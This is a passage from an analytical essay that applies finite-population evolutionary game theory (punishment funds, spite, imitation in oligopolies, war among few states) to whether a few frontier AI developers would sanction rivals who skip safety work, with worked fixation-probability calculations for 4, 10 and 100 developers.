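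Pool punishment has the same trouble getting started. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) studied it in an infinite population. When pool punishers were rare, they never spread, whether or not players could leave, even though the fund also fined passive compliers.

Adding a second fund, for rewards, did work. Some players pay into it, an outside source adds to their payments, and everyone who contributes to the project gets a share. If pool punishers receive an extra share, they can spread from very small numbers even when nobody can opt out. The reward fund then dies out, because pool punishers earn more than the players who pay for rewards. Sasaki and colleagues think the version without an exit is often more realistic, since people can hardly opt out of problems such as climate change. For AI developers,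 the outside source could be a government that topped up their spending on joint monitoring.

In finite populations, the outcome depends on whether players can see the punishment fund before they act. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) models 50 players in groups of five. Each supporter of a fund contributes 0.7, and defectors lose 1.5 for every supporter in their group. Players can also set up an antisocial fund that fines cooperators.

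If players cannot see the funds, punishment emerges but does not last. The population cycles from abstainers to supporters of the punishment fund, then to passive compliers, then to defectors, and back to abstainers. Antisocial funds never become common, but they give defectors another way to displace passive compliers. Allowing antisocial funds lowered cooperation by about 6% and raised abstaining from 44% to 46% of the time.

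If players can see which funds exist, they can adjust their behaviour accordingly. There are four ways to support funds (neither, either one or both) and 16 ways to respond to the funds in place, which makes 64 strategies, or 65 with abstaining. The population ends up divided between two kinds of player. Supporters pay for the fund that fines defectors. Opportunists pay for nothing, comply when that fund exists and defect when it does not.

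The balance between them follows from a short calculation. When everyone complies, each player earns 2. A supporter always has a fund in its group, since one supporter is enough to create it, and so earns 2 − 0.7 = 1.3. An opportunist earns 2 if at least one of the other four players is a supporter, and otherwise nothing. If x is the share of opportunists, the two earn the same when

2(1 − x⁴) = 1.3,

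which gives x = 77%. The remaining 23% are supporters, and they are enough to bring about cooperation in 73% of games. If a fund needs two supporters, their share rises to 43% and the share of games with a fund stays about the same, at 72%.

No other strategy can invade this mixture. A player that complies without a fund does worse than the opportunists, and one that defects despite the fund pays the fines. The mixture can also form without abstainers. In a population of defectors, players that would comply if there were a fund behave exactly like the others, so they can become common by chance. When a supporter then appears, these players start to comply.

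This looks like the most promising result for an industry that nobody can leave, but it depends on having many groups. Supporters keep up with opportunists only because some opportunists end up in groups without a fund, and four frontier developers form just one group. If one of them pays for enforcement, all four comply, but the payer earns 1.3 and the other three earn 2. Players that copy whoever earns most will stop paying, and the industry will go back to earning nothing. A developer would keep paying if it compared its 1.3 with the zero it would earn without a fund, instead of with its rivals' 2.

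### When leaving affects those who stay

In all of these games, abstainers have no effect on the project they stay out of. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, let each abstainer add to the pot or take from it. They otherwise kept the game of Hauert and colleagues, but used stronger selection and the pairwise-comparison rule, so their starting figure for punishers is 86% instead of 72%.

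| Income from leaving | Effect of each abstainer on the pot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | punishers 86% |
| 1 | adds 1 | punishers 88% |
| 1 | removes 1 | punishers 13%, abstainers 85% |
| 0.5 | none | punishers 86% |
| 0.5 | adds 1 | defectors 100% |

Harmful abstainers make returning to the project less attractive, so the population gets stuck outside it. Helpful abstainers can do more damage, because defectors share in what they add. If the income from leaving is only 0.5, defecting becomes the better choice and the population can no longer escape defection. With abstainers this helpful, punishers need the income from leaving to be above about 0.6.

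The income from leaving mattered most. Song and colleagues tried 10,000 random combinations of fines, costs and other values. When leaving brought a loss, defectors took over in the vast majority of cases, whatever effect abstainers had on the pot. Some exceptions occurred when abstainers were harmful, but in the main example punishers persisted only if the loss was no more than about 0.3.

### Can a frontier developer leave the race?

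In one sense, a company can opt out: it could stop training frontier models and sell computing power, or products built on other companies' models. If that brings a steady income, the company resembles the abstainer in the model of Hauert and colleagues. The cycle works only if this income is more than a developer earns when all are careless and less than it earns when all are careful. *The take it or leave it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas* makes a similar case that sanctions imposed by an institution become more efficient when participation is optional.

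Even then, the route from carelessness to punishment is strange for an AI industry, because with rare mutation it passes through a population made up entirely of abstainers. Every developer would have to give up frontier AI before any of them started again more carefully. This is easy to imagine among 100 hunters or farmers who decide each day whether to join in, but four companies that have spent years and enormous sums getting where they are would have to voluntarily halt the whole industry and then restart from nothing.

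The harder problem is that a developer that leaves the race may still face its dangers. In the original game, a project full of defectors is bad because its members earn nothing, and an abstainer avoids that by staying out. A careless AI race could be very profitable for its members and still be bad, because accidents could hurt everyone. Suppose each careless developer makes a profit of 2, and everyone, inside the race or out, faces an expected loss of 2 from accidents. The developers end up with zero, like the defectors in the model. But a company that leaves for an income of 1 ends up with −1, because it loses the profit and still faces the accidents, so no rival would copy it.

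Hauert and colleagues say much the same about the climate. Nobody can opt out of the climate, so in their terms participation is compulsory, and they expect widespread defection.

Whether the voluntary or the compulsory game fits better depends on the harm. If a careless release mainly drives away the developer's own customers, a rival can avoid the loss by leaving, and the voluntary game is a fair model. But the harms that justify a large alignment tax would mostly reach people who never took part. The compulsory game is the better model for those harms, so the freedom to leave gives little reason to expect punishers to appear. Any chance punishers have among four developers comes from the small number of players, which lets even a strategy that lowers its user's payoff take over fairly often.

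## Why harming a rival pays more when rivals are few

If developers copy whoever has the highest payoff, a developer can get ahead by hurting its rivals. Suppose all developers start with equal payoffs, and one takes a step that lowers its own payoff by 2 and each rival's by 3. It is worse off than before, but it now has the highest payoff, so the others copy it.

### Stability as a comparison with rivals

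Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, adapted the biologists' idea of a stable strategy to populations of any size. Suppose everyone uses strategy s and one player switches to s′. Let π(s′ | s, …, s) stand for the payoff from playing s′ when all the others play s. In the notation of Ania (2005), in *Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium in finite populations*, s is stable if, for every possible s′,

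π(s | s′, s, …, s) ≥ π(s′ | s, …, s).

The left side is what the players who stayed with s earn after the switch, when one of their rivals is the deviant. The right side is what the deviant earns at the same moment. A Nash equilibrium compares the deviant with its own past instead:

π(s | s, …, s) ≥ π(s′ | s, …, s).

Moving both terms of Schaffer's condition to one side shows that s is stable if no s′ makes the difference

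π(s′ | s, …, s) − π(s | s′, s, …, s)

greater than zero, which is its value when nobody switches. This difference is the deviant's relative payoff. A stable strategy is therefore a Nash equilibrium of a different game, one in which players care only about their lead. Ania regards agreement between the two kinds of stability as the exception.

The condition is that a lone newcomer must earn less than the residents, which is also the first of Nowak and colleagues' two conditions. Schaffer found that players who meet it act partly to lower their competitors' payoffs, and do so more strongly in smaller populations.

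### When a lone punisher comes out ahead

The punishment game averaged payoffs per encounter, but one punisher's effect on a whole industry is easier to see in yearly totals. Each year, every developer that keeps to the constraints pays the tax t once, and a punisher fines every defector once. The tax is now the full cost of caution, without subtracting the developer's share of the benefit, because its rivals receive the same share.

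A lone punisher among n − 1 defectors loses t + k(n − 1), and each defector loses f. The punisher comes out ahead if

f > t + k(n − 1).

With the values from the first example (t = 1, f = 2 and k = 0.3), the result changes between four developers and five:

| Developers | Punisher loses | Each defector loses | Punisher's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2 | −0.2 |
| 100 | 30.7 | 2 | −28.7 |

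An industry of four careless developers is in a Nash equilibrium, since a developer that starts punishing lowers its own payoff by 1.9. But the equilibrium is not stable in Schaffer's sense, because the punisher lowers each rival's payoff by 2 and so ends up 0.1 ahead. If one rival copies the punisher, the two remaining careless developers are each fined twice, and the punishers' lead grows to 2.4.

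The figure for 100 developers is extreme because one company is fining 99 others. Comparing single fines is fairer. Each fine lowers the punisher's payoff by k and the average rival's by f/(n − 1). With four developers, the punisher loses 0.3 and the average rival loses 0.67. With 100, the punisher still loses 0.3, but the average rival loses only 0.02. At these values, a fine improves the punisher's standing against the average rival in industries of up to seven developers.

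This is more favorable to punishment than any result in the infinite-population model, but second-order free-riding remains. In an industry with one punisher, one passive complier and two defectors, the punisher loses 1.6, each defector loses 2, and the passive complier loses only 1, so the others will copy the passive complier.

A more serious problem is that fining a rival improves a developer's relative payoff whether or not the rival deserved the fine. A developer that skips the constraints and fines its three careless rivals loses only 0.9, which puts it 1.1 ahead of them, compared with 0.1 if it had followed the constraints. If the other three copy it, all four fine each other and each loses 6.9 a year. A developer that then stops fining saves 0.9 but falls behind, because it still loses 6 while its rivals each lose 4.9. By Schaffer's definition, mutual fining is therefore stable against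 anyone who stops. Most models rule it out by allowing only compliers to punish, the kind of restriction that García and Traulsen criticise.

People seem to punish for such reasons too. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, reviewed laboratory and field studies and concluded that punishers often want to equalise or raise their own standing relative to the target, rather than to deter future cheating. Free-riders in a one-shot public goods game punished as much as cooperators did. Punishers frequently targeted people who had done nothing wrong, and punishment often led to retaliation. The design of the experiments may explain part of this, because a fine usually costs the target more than the punisher, which lets punishers get ahead cheaply. Companies can also get ahead of rivals cheaply. A lawsuit or a lobbying campaign against a competitor can be profitable whether or not the competitor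 is careless, and the company can give safety as a respectable reason for it.

### Why shared benefits do not reward restraint

Suppose a safety measure costs one developer 1 and benefits all four by 1.5 each, perhaps by preventing an accident that would turn customers against the whole industry. The developer gains 0.5, so it would take the measure out of plain self-interest. But its three rivals gain 1.5 each without spending anything, which leaves it 1 behind. If the benefit were 100 each, it would still be 1 behind. Writing b for what each developer receives and c for the cost,

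(b − c) − b = −c.

When developers compare their profits, a benefit they all share equally cancels out, leaving only the cost to the developer that paid for it. Developers that copy the leader will therefore drop a measure that was making all of them richer, including the one that paid.

In the game of Hauert and colleagues, small groups helped contributors because a player in a group of two gets back 1.5 for every 1 they contribute. This helps when the two belong to a larger population and are compared with players in other groups. If they are the whole population and only one contributes, the other also gets 1.5 and finishes 1 ahead of the contributor.

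The same cancelling makes punishing harder. When four players form a single group in that game, a punisher pays 1 into the pot and each player, including the punisher, gets 0.75 back. The punisher loses only 0.25 by contributing, but falls behind the others by 1. Imposing three fines takes another 0.9, bringing its relative loss to 1.9, while each defector loses 1 in fines. This is why its chance of taking over was 22%, below the neutral 25%, despite the small number of players.

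Ania gives a starker example, in which everyone's benefit depends on whoever makes the least effort. Each player earns *a* times the lowest effort in the group, minus *b* times its own effort, where *a* is greater than *b*. An industry whose reputation is only as good as its least careful member would be an example. Every common level of effort is a Nash equilibrium, but only zero effort is stable. Suppose that *a* is 3, *b* is 1, and everyone makes an effort of 5 and earns 10. If one player drops to 4, it earns 8, which is less than before but more than the others, who now earn 7. The others can raise their payoff to 8 by copying it, so they do. The same thing happens when a player drops to 3, and so on until everyone's effort and payoff are zero.

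An accident that harms all four developers equally also leaves their ranking unchanged, so imitation gives them no reason to prevent it. Harm to people outside the industry is not counted in the ranking.

### When the two kinds of stability agree

Ania identifies several kinds of game in which maximising relative payoff leads to the same outcome as maximising one's own. In one kind, the players divide a fixed total. The average payoff cannot change, so a player that does worse than before must also do worse than the others. Developers competing for a fixed number of customers, with nothing else at stake, would be playing such a game.

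The two also agree when any change of strategy affects the player who makes it more than it affects anyone else. This matters for safety work because not all of its benefits are shared. If a hospital buys from the developer with the best safety record, most of the gain goes to that developer, so its safety work can leave it better off relative to its rivals as well as in absolute terms. Imitation discourages measures whose benefits spread evenly, such as publishing a new method for testing models or slowing down so that others can catch up on safety.

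Ania's remaining case is a game in which copying the most successful player always improves the copier's own payoff. In such games, which include the minimum-effort game and price competition between identical firms whose costs rise with output, every stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium, but many Nash equilibria are not stable. In Ania's example with two firms, any common price between 2 and about 4.29 is a Nash equilibrium, but only 3.33 is stable. Above 3.33, a firm can undercut its rival slightly and take all the profit. Below 3.33, a firm can raise its price and sell nothing, leaving its rival to supply the whole market at a loss, so which price is stable depends partly on the firms' power to harm each other.

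### What happens in markets with a few firms

Economists have studied relative payoff mostly in oligopolies, markets with a few sellers. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, challenged the view that competition weeds out firms that do not maximise profit. A firm with market power can give up some profit to hurt its competitors more than it hurts itself, which makes it more likely to survive than they are.

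The standard example is a market in which each firm decides how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Holding back output resembles holding back on speed in AI, since it costs the firm that does it and helps all the others. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2008), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, used a market with three firms, no production costs and a price equal to 120 minus total output:

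| | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest joint profit | 20 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Nash equilibrium | 30 | 30 | 900 |
| Competitive output | 40 | 0 | 0 |

If all three firms produce 30 and one raises its output to 40, its profit falls from 900 to 800, but the others' profits fall to 600. The others copy it because it earns more, and all three end up earning nothing. Imitation also keeps them from returning to 30. A firm that cuts its output from 40 to 30 raises its own profit from 0 to 300, but its rivals now earn 400, so they don't copy it and it has reason to copy them.

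Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, proved that this happens in general. Firms in the model copy whichever of them earned most in the last period and occasionally choose an output at random. As these random choices become rarer, the market spends almost all its time at competitive output, however few firms there are. Customers benefit, but the firms lose all the profit they could have made by producing less. Schipper (2004), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the result to other games, including the use of common resources and contests in which players spend money to win a prize. A race to build the most capable AI resembles those contests more than it resembles a market for identical goods.

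The proof assumes that all firms have identical costs. Apesteguia and colleagues showed that it fails if fixed costs, which do not depend on output, differ even slightly. A firm with lower fixed costs can move to a slightly different output and still earn the most, and the others copy it without realising that its lower costs explain its success. If firms can adjust output in small enough steps, repeated copying can lead the industry to any common output. In simulations, a small advantage for one firm raised profits by more than a third.

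Frontier developers differ widely, which could help restraint. A developer with cheaper chips or a rich parent company could keep to safety constraints and still be the most profitable, leading others to copy it. In the punishment game's notation, its advantage would have to be larger than t.

But the break did not appear when Apesteguia and colleagues tested it. They had 45 students play the three-firm game for 60 rounds. After each round, the students saw their rivals' choices and profits, but not the formula that determined the profits. In eight of the fifteen groups, one player received a bonus of 50 per round, which has the same effect as lower fixed costs. Average output was 34.1 without the bonus and 34.7 with it, and the most common choice was 40 in both cases. Profits were about 40% below the Nash level either way. The students may have been trying to beat each other. A fixed bonus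 does not change which output gives the biggest lead, so players with that aim would still choose 40. In the version published in 2010, Apesteguia and colleagues instead attributed the results to a mixture of imitation and other kinds of learning.

Other experiments give reason to doubt that people imitate so readily. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (2003), in *Imitation of Successful Behaviour in Cournot Markets*, expected students to copy more when they had little time and confusing information. They marked the most profitable choice on the screen to make copying easy, but the students did not copy more. In another session, only the firm with the higher profit in each pair was paid, and tied firms split the money. By the last two rounds, every player was choosing competitive output. Relative payoff can matter without imitation if players believe that only the leader will be rewarded. Developers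 who think that the first company to build a far more capable system will capture most of the value are in a similar position.

How long people play also matters. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, ran the game for 1,200 rounds of four seconds each. For the first 50 rounds, markets with two and three firms were highly competitive, as in earlier studies. After about 100 rounds output began to fall, and it kept falling past the Nash level:

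| | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive output | 6 | 4 |
| Nash equilibrium | 3 | 2.67 |
| Highest joint profit | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Median in the last 400 rounds | 0.28 | 2.08 |

Players had stopped copying the most profitable rival and started matching the others' average output. When one player raised output, the others soon did the same, which removed the gain, and when that player cut it again, they followed. Friedman and colleagues describe this as a simple form of punishment and forgiveness, which the players managed without working out their best response. A third firm made it much harder, and most of the learning took hundreds of rounds. Developers make perhaps a few decisions a year on the scale of delaying a model, so if they learned no faster than the students, they would still be in the competitive phase. But they do know much more about their industry than the students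 knew about the game.

### War among a few states

For state programmes, the relevant punishment may be force. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) applies Schaffer's definition to a small number of states that must share something valuable or fight over it. Each state faces one randomly chosen opponent and a randomly chosen division, and either state can make war more likely by refusing that division. In a war, both spend resources, and a state's chance of winning depends on its spending and its strength.

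Let b be a state's strength as a fraction of the pair's combined strength. A state that maximises its own payoff accepts any peaceful share of at least b². A state following the stable strategy holds out for

b · (1 + (n − 2)b) / (n − 1).

When the two are equally strong, this comes to (1/4) · n/(n − 1). The table shows what it means for different numbers of states:

| | Smallest peaceful share accepted | Expected payoff from war |
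|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 25% | 25% |
| Stable strategy, 100 states | 25.3% | 24.7% |
| Stable strategy, 4 states | 33% | 17% |
| Stable strategy, 2 states | 50% | 0 |

With four states, a state turns down 30% of the prize and fights a war that it expects to leave it with 17%, because the war would also leave its opponent with 17% instead of 70%. With only two states, their spending on fighting uses up the whole prize, yet each would still rather fight than accept less than half.

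If the two rivals are unequal, they will both accept a peaceful division only if it is exactly proportional to their strength. So if each thinks it is even slightly stronger than the other believes it to be, no division is acceptable to both. That would be discouraging for the United States and China, whose relative strength in AI is hard to measure.

How far this applies to states depends on whether anything selects them for relative success. The working paper suggests that governments imitate more successful ones. The published version, *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015), suggests instead that successful governments keep their ways of deciding, while unsuccessful ones lose office or try new ones. With only two states, either process has few governments to select among, and few governments fall because a foreign rival did better. The published version also cites laboratory evidence,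 which does not depend on selection among states. In an experiment by Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, stronger players often refused an equal split and fought, though this lowered their own payoff considerably.

### Is it spite?

Schaffer called this behaviour spiteful. Biologists use the word for an act that reduces both the actor's fitness and the victim's, and they disagree about whether a small population is enough to produce it. In 1970 W. D. Hamilton suggested that a small population could be enough, because each animal in it is less related to the others than it is, on average, to the whole population, which includes itself. Several later models reached the same conclusion, including one by Smead and Forber in 2012.

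In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) argue that these models describe selfishness. If the population stays the same size, offspring that the victims lose make room for the offspring of others, including the actor's. In a population of N, the actor receives 1/N of this benefit, which is a quarter when there are four animals and 1% when there are a hundred. Indiscriminate harm spreads only when the actor gains more offspring this way than it loses by doing the harm. In their model of animals that take more territory than they need, the stable size of a territory is inversely proportional to the population, so it would be 25 times as large among four animals as among a hundred. In their view, an act is truly spiteful only if the actor picks out victims less related to it than the animals that benefit.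 The biologist Daniel Krupp would instead classify an act by its immediate effects alone, which would make oversized territories spiteful again.

Both sides agree about when harmful behaviour spreads but differ over what counts as the actor's gain, and the difference matters in practice for companies. The lone punisher among four developers loses 1.9 in money, even as its strategy spreads. An animal's fitness consists of its descendants, but a company does not profit from being copied, so the 1.9 is a real loss to its shareholders. If fining a rival brings in the rival's customers, the true cost of punishing is less than k and may be negative, which would give the company an ordinary commercial reason to punish whether or not anyone imitates it.

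Prejudice can also favour harm, even in larger populations. Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, simulated populations of 10, 20 and 100 players who divided a sum of money in pairs. One player proposed a split, and if the other refused it, neither got anything. A spiteful player offered little and demanded a lot. Some players were also prejudiced, which made them more generous to each other and harsher to everyone else. When prejudice was weak, spite became rarer as the population grew, as Schaffer's result would suggest. When prejudice exceeded a threshold, spite became more common as the population grew, reaching about half of the players in populations of 100 when selection was strong. Patra and colleagues think that mutation and chance keep bringing other strategies into small populations, which holds back whichever one is dominant.

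In these simulations, whether an agent harms its opponent depends on who the opponent is, which may be why harm does not require a small population. Developers can discriminate in the same way. For instance, American companies could share security findings with each other and withhold them from Chinese companies. Adding more companies to each side would not necessarily make withholding less attractive.

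## A worked example with 4, 10 and 100 developers

This section follows a single case from the first punisher to the long-run shares. It uses the same invented values as the first example (t = 1, f = 2 and k = 0.3), again counted in yearly totals.

Developers copy each other by pairwise comparison, with a selection strength of w = 1. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, a model of why people feel guilt, uses the same value, in line with earlier models and experiments on people. At this strength, a developer whose payoff is one year's tax below a rival's copies that rival 73% of the time.

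Mutation is rare, and a developer that mutates is equally likely to adopt either of the other two strategies. For n developers, *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) counts mutation as rare if it makes up less than 1/(n ln n) of all steps, which is 18% for four developers, 4% for ten and 0.2% for a hundred. In *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*, Traulsen and colleagues set a stricter limit, far below 1/n², which is 6% for four developers and 0.01% for a hundred. Both limits allow more mutation when there are fewer developers. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) treats the method as valid somewhat beyond the strict limit.

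### Four developers

With i punishers and n − i defectors, each punisher loses t + k(n − i) a year and each defector loses fi. The punishers' lead is therefore

fi − k(n − i) − t.

For four developers, the steps are:

| Punishers | Punisher's payoff | Defector's payoff | Lead | Running total of leads | e^(−running total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | −2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.905 |
| 2 | −1.6 | −4 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.082 |
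| 3 | −1.3 | −6 | 4.7 | 7.2 | 0.001 |

The fixation formula adds 1 to the last column and inverts the sum:

1 / (1 + 0.905 + 0.082 + 0.001) = 0.50.

If one of the four developers starts punishing, the practice spreads to all four in half of cases, twice the 25% expected by chance alone. Most of the risk that it dies out is at the first step. With one punisher, the next change in the number of punishers is an increase 52% of the time. This rises to 92% with two punishers and 99% with three. If two developers start punishing together, the practice spreads to all four in 96% of cases.

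A lone defector among three punishers has about a 0.04% chance of taking over, which is the punisher's probability of 0.50 multiplied by e^(−7.2).

### Adding passive compliers

Passive compliers always earn 1 less than defectors, however many there are of each. For a newcomer with a constant lead of v, Traulsen and Hauert give a shorter version of the fixation formula:

φ_1 = (1 − e^(−wv)) / (1 − e^(−wvn)).

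Setting v to −1 gives a passive complier's chance among defectors, and setting it to 1 gives a defector's chance among passive compliers. Punishers and passive compliers replace each other with the neutral probability of 1/4. That completes the list for four developers:

| Everyone else is a | Newcomer | Chance of taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Defector | Punisher | 50% |
| Defector | Passive complier | 3% |
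| Passive complier | Defector | 64% |
| Passive complier | Punisher | 25% |
| Punisher | Passive complier | 25% |
| Punisher | Defector | 0.04% |

If P, C and D are the shares of time at all punishers, all passive compliers and all defectors, moves into and out of each state balance when

- P × (0.25 + 0.0004) = C × 0.25 + D × 0.503
- C × (0.25 + 0.644) = P × 0.25 + D × 0.032.

Together with P + C + D = 1, this gives 61% for punishers, 18% for passive compliers and 21% for defectors. The developers therefore keep to the constraints 79% of the time, compared with 5% if nobody could punish.

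### How drift removes punishers

When punishers in this industry are replaced, defectors replace them directly only about one time in 670. The rest of the time, one developer first stops punishing but keeps complying, and the others happen to copy it. Half of all mutations produce a passive complier like this, which spreads to the whole industry a quarter of the time, so punishers last for eight mutations on average.

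To put this in years, suppose that each developer changes its policy at random once a decade and that copying is much faster. The four together then produce a mutation every two and a half years, and an all-punisher industry lasts about 20 years. Passive compliers take over next and last about six years. Defectors replace them 72% of the time, and punishers return the other 28%. Defectors last about nine years and are nearly always replaced by punishers.

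With 100 developers, drift would also take about 20 years to remove punishers, because a neutral strategy takes over at the same rate however many developers there are.

These averages are long for such a young industry. If frontier developers all started as defectors and changed strategy this rarely, they could well go most of a decade without any punisher taking over.

### Ten developers, and a hundred

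The same steps for larger industries give these results, in which each punisher still fines each defector the full 2:

| Developers | Lone punisher's chance | Punishers | Passive compliers | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| 10 | 10% | 51% | 7% | 42% |
| 100 | below 10^(−84) | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

With ten developers, the first punisher has nine rivals to fine and ends the year 1.7 behind them. Once there are two punishers, each ends the year 0.6 ahead of the others. The initial loss and the later gains nearly cancel out, so a lone punisher has a 10.4% chance of taking over, compared with 10% by chance alone. Punishers still have the largest share because passive compliers can replace them only by luck, and succeed just 10% of the time.

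With a hundred developers, punishers do not lead until there are 14 of them. Getting from one to 14 means winning a long series of comparisons against the odds. A passive complier has a better chance of displacing defectors because it spends nothing on imposing fines, but that chance is still less than one in 10^43.

But the chance that punishers take over rises sharply if enough developers start punishing together. In a population of 100 with no passive compliers, that chance is 21% with 13 initial punishers, 81% with 14, and 99% with 15.

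### Dividing the sanctions by the number of rivals

In the calculations so far, a defector facing three punishers loses three full fines. Many models instead keep this total the same as the population grows. *Evolution of cooperation with joint liability* (Wang, Su and Wang, 2021) divides both the fine and the punishment cost by n − 1, so neither total grows without limit. Its main example uses the same tax, fine and cost as this one. With four developers, dividing by 3 means each fine takes 0.67 from the defector and costs the punisher 0.1.

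The punishers' leads with one, two and three punishers become −0.63, 0.13 and 0.90, instead of 0.1, 2.4 and 4.7. The results are much worse for them:

| Developers | Lone punisher's chance | Punishers | Passive compliers | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| 100 | below 10^(−16) | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

Averaging a developer's payoffs over its encounters, instead of adding them up, makes the alignment tax larger relative to the sanctions. Traulsen and colleagues added the payoffs up when they introduced pairwise comparison, while Traulsen and Hauert's later review averages them. In a game made up entirely of encounters, averaging among four players has the same effect as cutting w to a third. But a developer pays the alignment tax once a year, however many rivals it has, so averaging divides the sanctions by three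 and leaves the tax unchanged. This has the same effect as cutting w to a third and tripling the tax.

Two of the six probabilities listed earlier change. A lone punisher now replaces defectors 19% of the time instead of 50%, and a lone defector replaces punishers 13% of the time instead of almost never. Neither change alone would put defectors ahead. With only the first, punishers would still lead by 45% to 41%, and with only the second, by 53% to 32%.

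Punishers can lead even when sanctions are below full strength. With four developers, punishers and defectors are level when sanctions are at 42% of full size, with each fine about 0.83 and costing the punisher 0.12. Even the weaker sanctions raise the share of time spent at compliance from 5% to 47%.

The replicator equation also uses averages, which explains its high threshold of 57%. Among a hundred developers with averaged sanctions, punishers likewise need to number 57 to gain an advantage, compared with 14 when sanctions are at full size.

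### Which sanctions are full-size?

A sanction is full-size if each additional punisher imposes a whole new loss on the defector, and punishing each additional defector costs the punisher as much as punishing the last. Cutting off a rival's access to a product comes close. In August 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the programming interface of its Claude models, after finding that OpenAI's engineers were using Anthropic's coding tool to test GPT-5. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) describes the dispute. If a second supplier had also cut OpenAI off, OpenAI would have suffered a separate loss. Each supplier also gives up the revenue from every customer it drops.

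A year later OpenAI said it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding-tool company owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. The planned date is 12 November 2026 (Moon, *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, 2026). OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI To Cut off AI Models For Spacex-Owned Cursor*, 2026).

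The two cases show that developers can impose sanctions of this size and will do so in contract disputes, but neither company was punishing a rival for skipping safety work. In the first case, OpenAI argued that its access had helped with benchmarking and safety improvements, so the cut-off may even have made safety work harder.

Averaged sanctions look more like a fixed enforcement budget. A developer might be able to afford to investigate one rival a year, chosen at random. With four developers, each punisher would then investigate a given defector one year in three on average. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* models people who punish only some of the time and finds that this spreads the burden of punishing around the group. In groups of 25, an average 10% chance of punishing a free-rider was enough to produce nearly 95% cooperation, because someone usually acted.

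A developer with a small budget for fines would do better to aim them at defectors than to choose targets at random. If each punisher can impose one full fine a year and always aims it at a defector, then, using average payoffs, punishers account for 51% of the time among four developers and defectors for 34%. With ten developers, punishers account for only 23% and defectors for 73%, but the punishers' share is still more than twice what it is with averaged sanctions. Punishers can only aim fines if they know who has skipped the constraints, so a budget for monitoring may be worth more than a larger budget for fines.

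Wang and colleagues propose strengthening weak sanctions by having outsiders hold the whole group responsible. In their model, a lender deals with borrowers one at a time and stops lending to anyone after the first default. Customers or insurers could similarly abandon every AI company after one company's accident. Among 100 borrowers, averaged punishment alone left defectors dominant, but adding this rule cut their share to below 20%. The rule does not help with four developers, however. With w = 1 and a loan that earns its borrower 3, defectors account for 56% of the time, slightly more than without the rule. When everyone defects, only one borrower gets a loan before the lender stops, which is one in four in the small group but one in a hundred in the large one.

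### Weaker and stronger selection

Nobody has measured how strongly payoff differences decide what AI developers copy, so it matters how much the results depend on w. The table gives the punishers' share of time first and the defectors' second:

| Selection strength | 4 developers, full-size sanctions | 4 developers, averaged sanctions | 10 developers, full-size sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (chance alone) | 33% / 33% | 33% / 33% | 33% / 33% |
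| 0.1 | 41% / 29% | 34% / 36% | 58% / 15% |
| 1 | 61% / 21% | 35% / 53% | 51% / 42% |
| 3 | 64% / 22% | 25% / 70% | 5% / 94% |

With four developers, the choice between full-size and averaged sanctions determines which strategy leads at every selection strength shown, and the strength, w, mostly affects the size of the lead. With ten developers, w also affects which strategy leads. When w is 0.1, the first punisher's deficit of 1.7 has little effect, but the leads of later punishers, which grow to 16.7, still matter. As w rises, fewer punishers survive the first step, and defectors take the lead at about w = 1.13. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* warns that changing the selection strength can change which strategy comes first, and here a small change is enough. Wang and colleagues also found that cooperation did best at intermediate selection strengths.

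Very weak selection has a simple rule. Wang and colleagues say that selection supports cooperation if defectors have less than a third of the time, and for large populations without joint liability they derive the condition f − k > 4t. Working through the same steps for n developers gives

- f − k > 4t/n with full-size sanctions
- f − k > 4t(n − 1)/n with averaged sanctions.

The left side of the inequality is 1.7 in the example. With four developers, it has to exceed 1 for full-size sanctions and 3 for averaged ones, so only full-size sanctions meet the condition.

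The first condition gets easier to meet as the industry grows, because the total fines grow while the tax stays the same. Even a hundred developers would all be punishers nearly half the time if w were 0.01, but at 0.1 they would be back to defecting more than 99.9% of the time.

With four developers and full-size sanctions, the punishers' share avoids this reversal and keeps rising with w, towards 71%, but only because the first punisher has a lead of 0.1. That lead disappears if k, the cost of imposing a fine, exceeds a third of a unit. At w = 1, raising k from 0.3 to 0.35 only lowers the punishers' share from 61% to 60%. Under extremely strong selection, the same increase lowers it from 71% to almost nothing, because no developer would then copy a punisher that was even slightly behind.

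## Finite-population models of AI races

Since 2019, a group around The Anh Han of Teesside University has applied these methods to AI, in models that treat development as a race. The group calculates when copying successful rivals leads developers to skip safety work, and whether sanctions can prevent it. The models nearly always contain 100 developers, so the results need recalculating for an industry of four.

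### The race

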